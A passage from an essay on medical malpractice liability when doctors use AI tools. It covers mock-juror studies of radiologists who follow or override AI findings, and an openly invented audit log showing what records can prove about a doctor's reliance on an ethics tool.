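Going against correct advice was therefore riskier for the radiologist than sharing the AI's mistake. The jurors weren't necessarily punishing disobedience, since an AI finding a bleed suggests that a careful person could have found it, and a bleed that the AI also misses seems harder to see. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid blame might take the result as a reason to follow the AI whenever the two disagree, but the experiment didn't include radiologists who followed a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient, so it doesn't show that deferring is always safer.

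Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist had missed it, learning that half of the AI's alarms were false reduced the share who blamed the radiologist from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. A sensible radiologist would often have to dismiss such alarms. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both had missed the bleed, the share fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

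A doctor who overrides an ethics tool can't count on this protection, because nobody can say how often the tool's moral verdicts are wrong. A jury might instead see the tool's own "confidence: 85%", which sounds like a low error rate and could make the doctor look reckless. A developer that displayed this figure without being able to define it would be putting the doctor at risk.

A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged an error. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available; in the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist missed the bleed in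 both versions, but nearly 75 per cent of participants found a failure in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53 per cent after two.

The participants seem to have judged the radiologist on how the decision was made as well as on its result, giving credit for forming an independent view. Asking doctors for their own opinion first would also give an honest doctor evidence to show a court. But a hospital could introduce the first reading purely as legal protection, and doctors could rush through it. Participants were told that both readings had taken place, and the study didn't test whether they would distinguish a careful first reading from a perfunctory one.

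Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The reported verdicts concern only the radiologist, so they don't show whether people would have blamed the hospital or the AI's developer if asked. This matters if the radiologist is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

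### An audit of one decision

The woman recovers and complains, and the hospital asks an auditor to find out how the doctor used the tool. The system's log and the patient's notes contain these invented entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| **02:47:30** | The tool receives the directive and the admission notes |
| **02:48:05** | It returns "Ventilate for seven days, then review", a 640-word reasoning trail and "confidence: 85%" |
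| **02:49:10** | The doctor's screen displays the recommendation, with the trail hidden behind a button |
| **02:49:40** | He opens the trail |
| **02:50:20** | He closes it |
| **02:50:25** | He clicks "agree" and the ventilator order goes out |
| **03:15:00** | He writes in the notes: "Directive concerns permanent dependence. Considered and set aside." |

The record can prove almost completely what the tool said, if the system stored the exact output and nobody could alter it later. The auditor also needs the input and the version of the tool. Asking the same question again next month may not reproduce the output, because the developer may have updated the model and a chatbot can give a different answer anyway. The stored input shows that the tool never received the daughter's story about the brother. The record proves which reasons the tool displayed, but not that they produced the recommendation.

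The log shows what the screen displayed and for how long, but not what the doctor read. It is better evidence of what he didn't read. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so the trail would have taken him more than two and a half minutes, but he had it open for only 40 seconds. He might have skimmed it or gone straight to the part about the directive, but he almost certainly didn't read all of it. If he had never opened it, the hospital couldn't claim that he had relied on the reasons in it.

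The record is weakest on what the doctor weighed. His note gives a reason, but he wrote it 25 minutes after the order, and it repeats the tool's argument. He may have reached the same view himself while examining the patient, or he may have copied the argument to justify accepting the recommendation. He agreed 75 seconds after seeing the recommendation, but he could have thought about the directive for an hour beforehand, so the timing doesn't show which happened.

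A second doctor, with the same patient and the same recommendation, might leave better evidence. Before opening the tool, she writes that she is inclined to honour the directive but doesn't know whether it covers curable illness. After reading the recommendation, she phones the family physician, who can't remember the conversation, and then she agrees to ventilate. She makes the same decision as the first doctor, but her record includes an opinion she held before the advice and a check the tool hadn't prompted. Either would be hard to invent afterwards if the system had timed her first entry and the phone company had timed the call. The record still doesn't show how much weight she gave to the refusal, or whether the tool's confidence was decisive.

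Courts would use these records differently under the two legal tests. Under the British test, a court could examine the single decision and ask whether the doctor's involvement was meaningful, and the second doctor would have a much stronger case. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court would look for a pattern, such as doctors following 197 of the tool's last 200 recommendations to ventilate, and the second doctor's phone call would count for little against that pattern.

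An auditor should also check how much harder it is to disagree with the system than to agree. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, treats an override as inadequate if staff have to escalate it to someone else or if the system doesn't record it. If the doctor had to complete a form and wake a senior colleague to reject the recommendation, his click is weaker evidence that he agreed. The law firm DLA Piper sensibly advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. But a hospital that asks for reasons only when doctors disagree learns nothing about the other decisions and gives doctors another reason to agree.

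If the woman complains eight months later, the hospital may have deleted the tool's log without breaking the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping it. Hospitals generally keep patients' notes for years, so the main evidence left would be two sentences the doctor wrote in them after ordering the ventilator.
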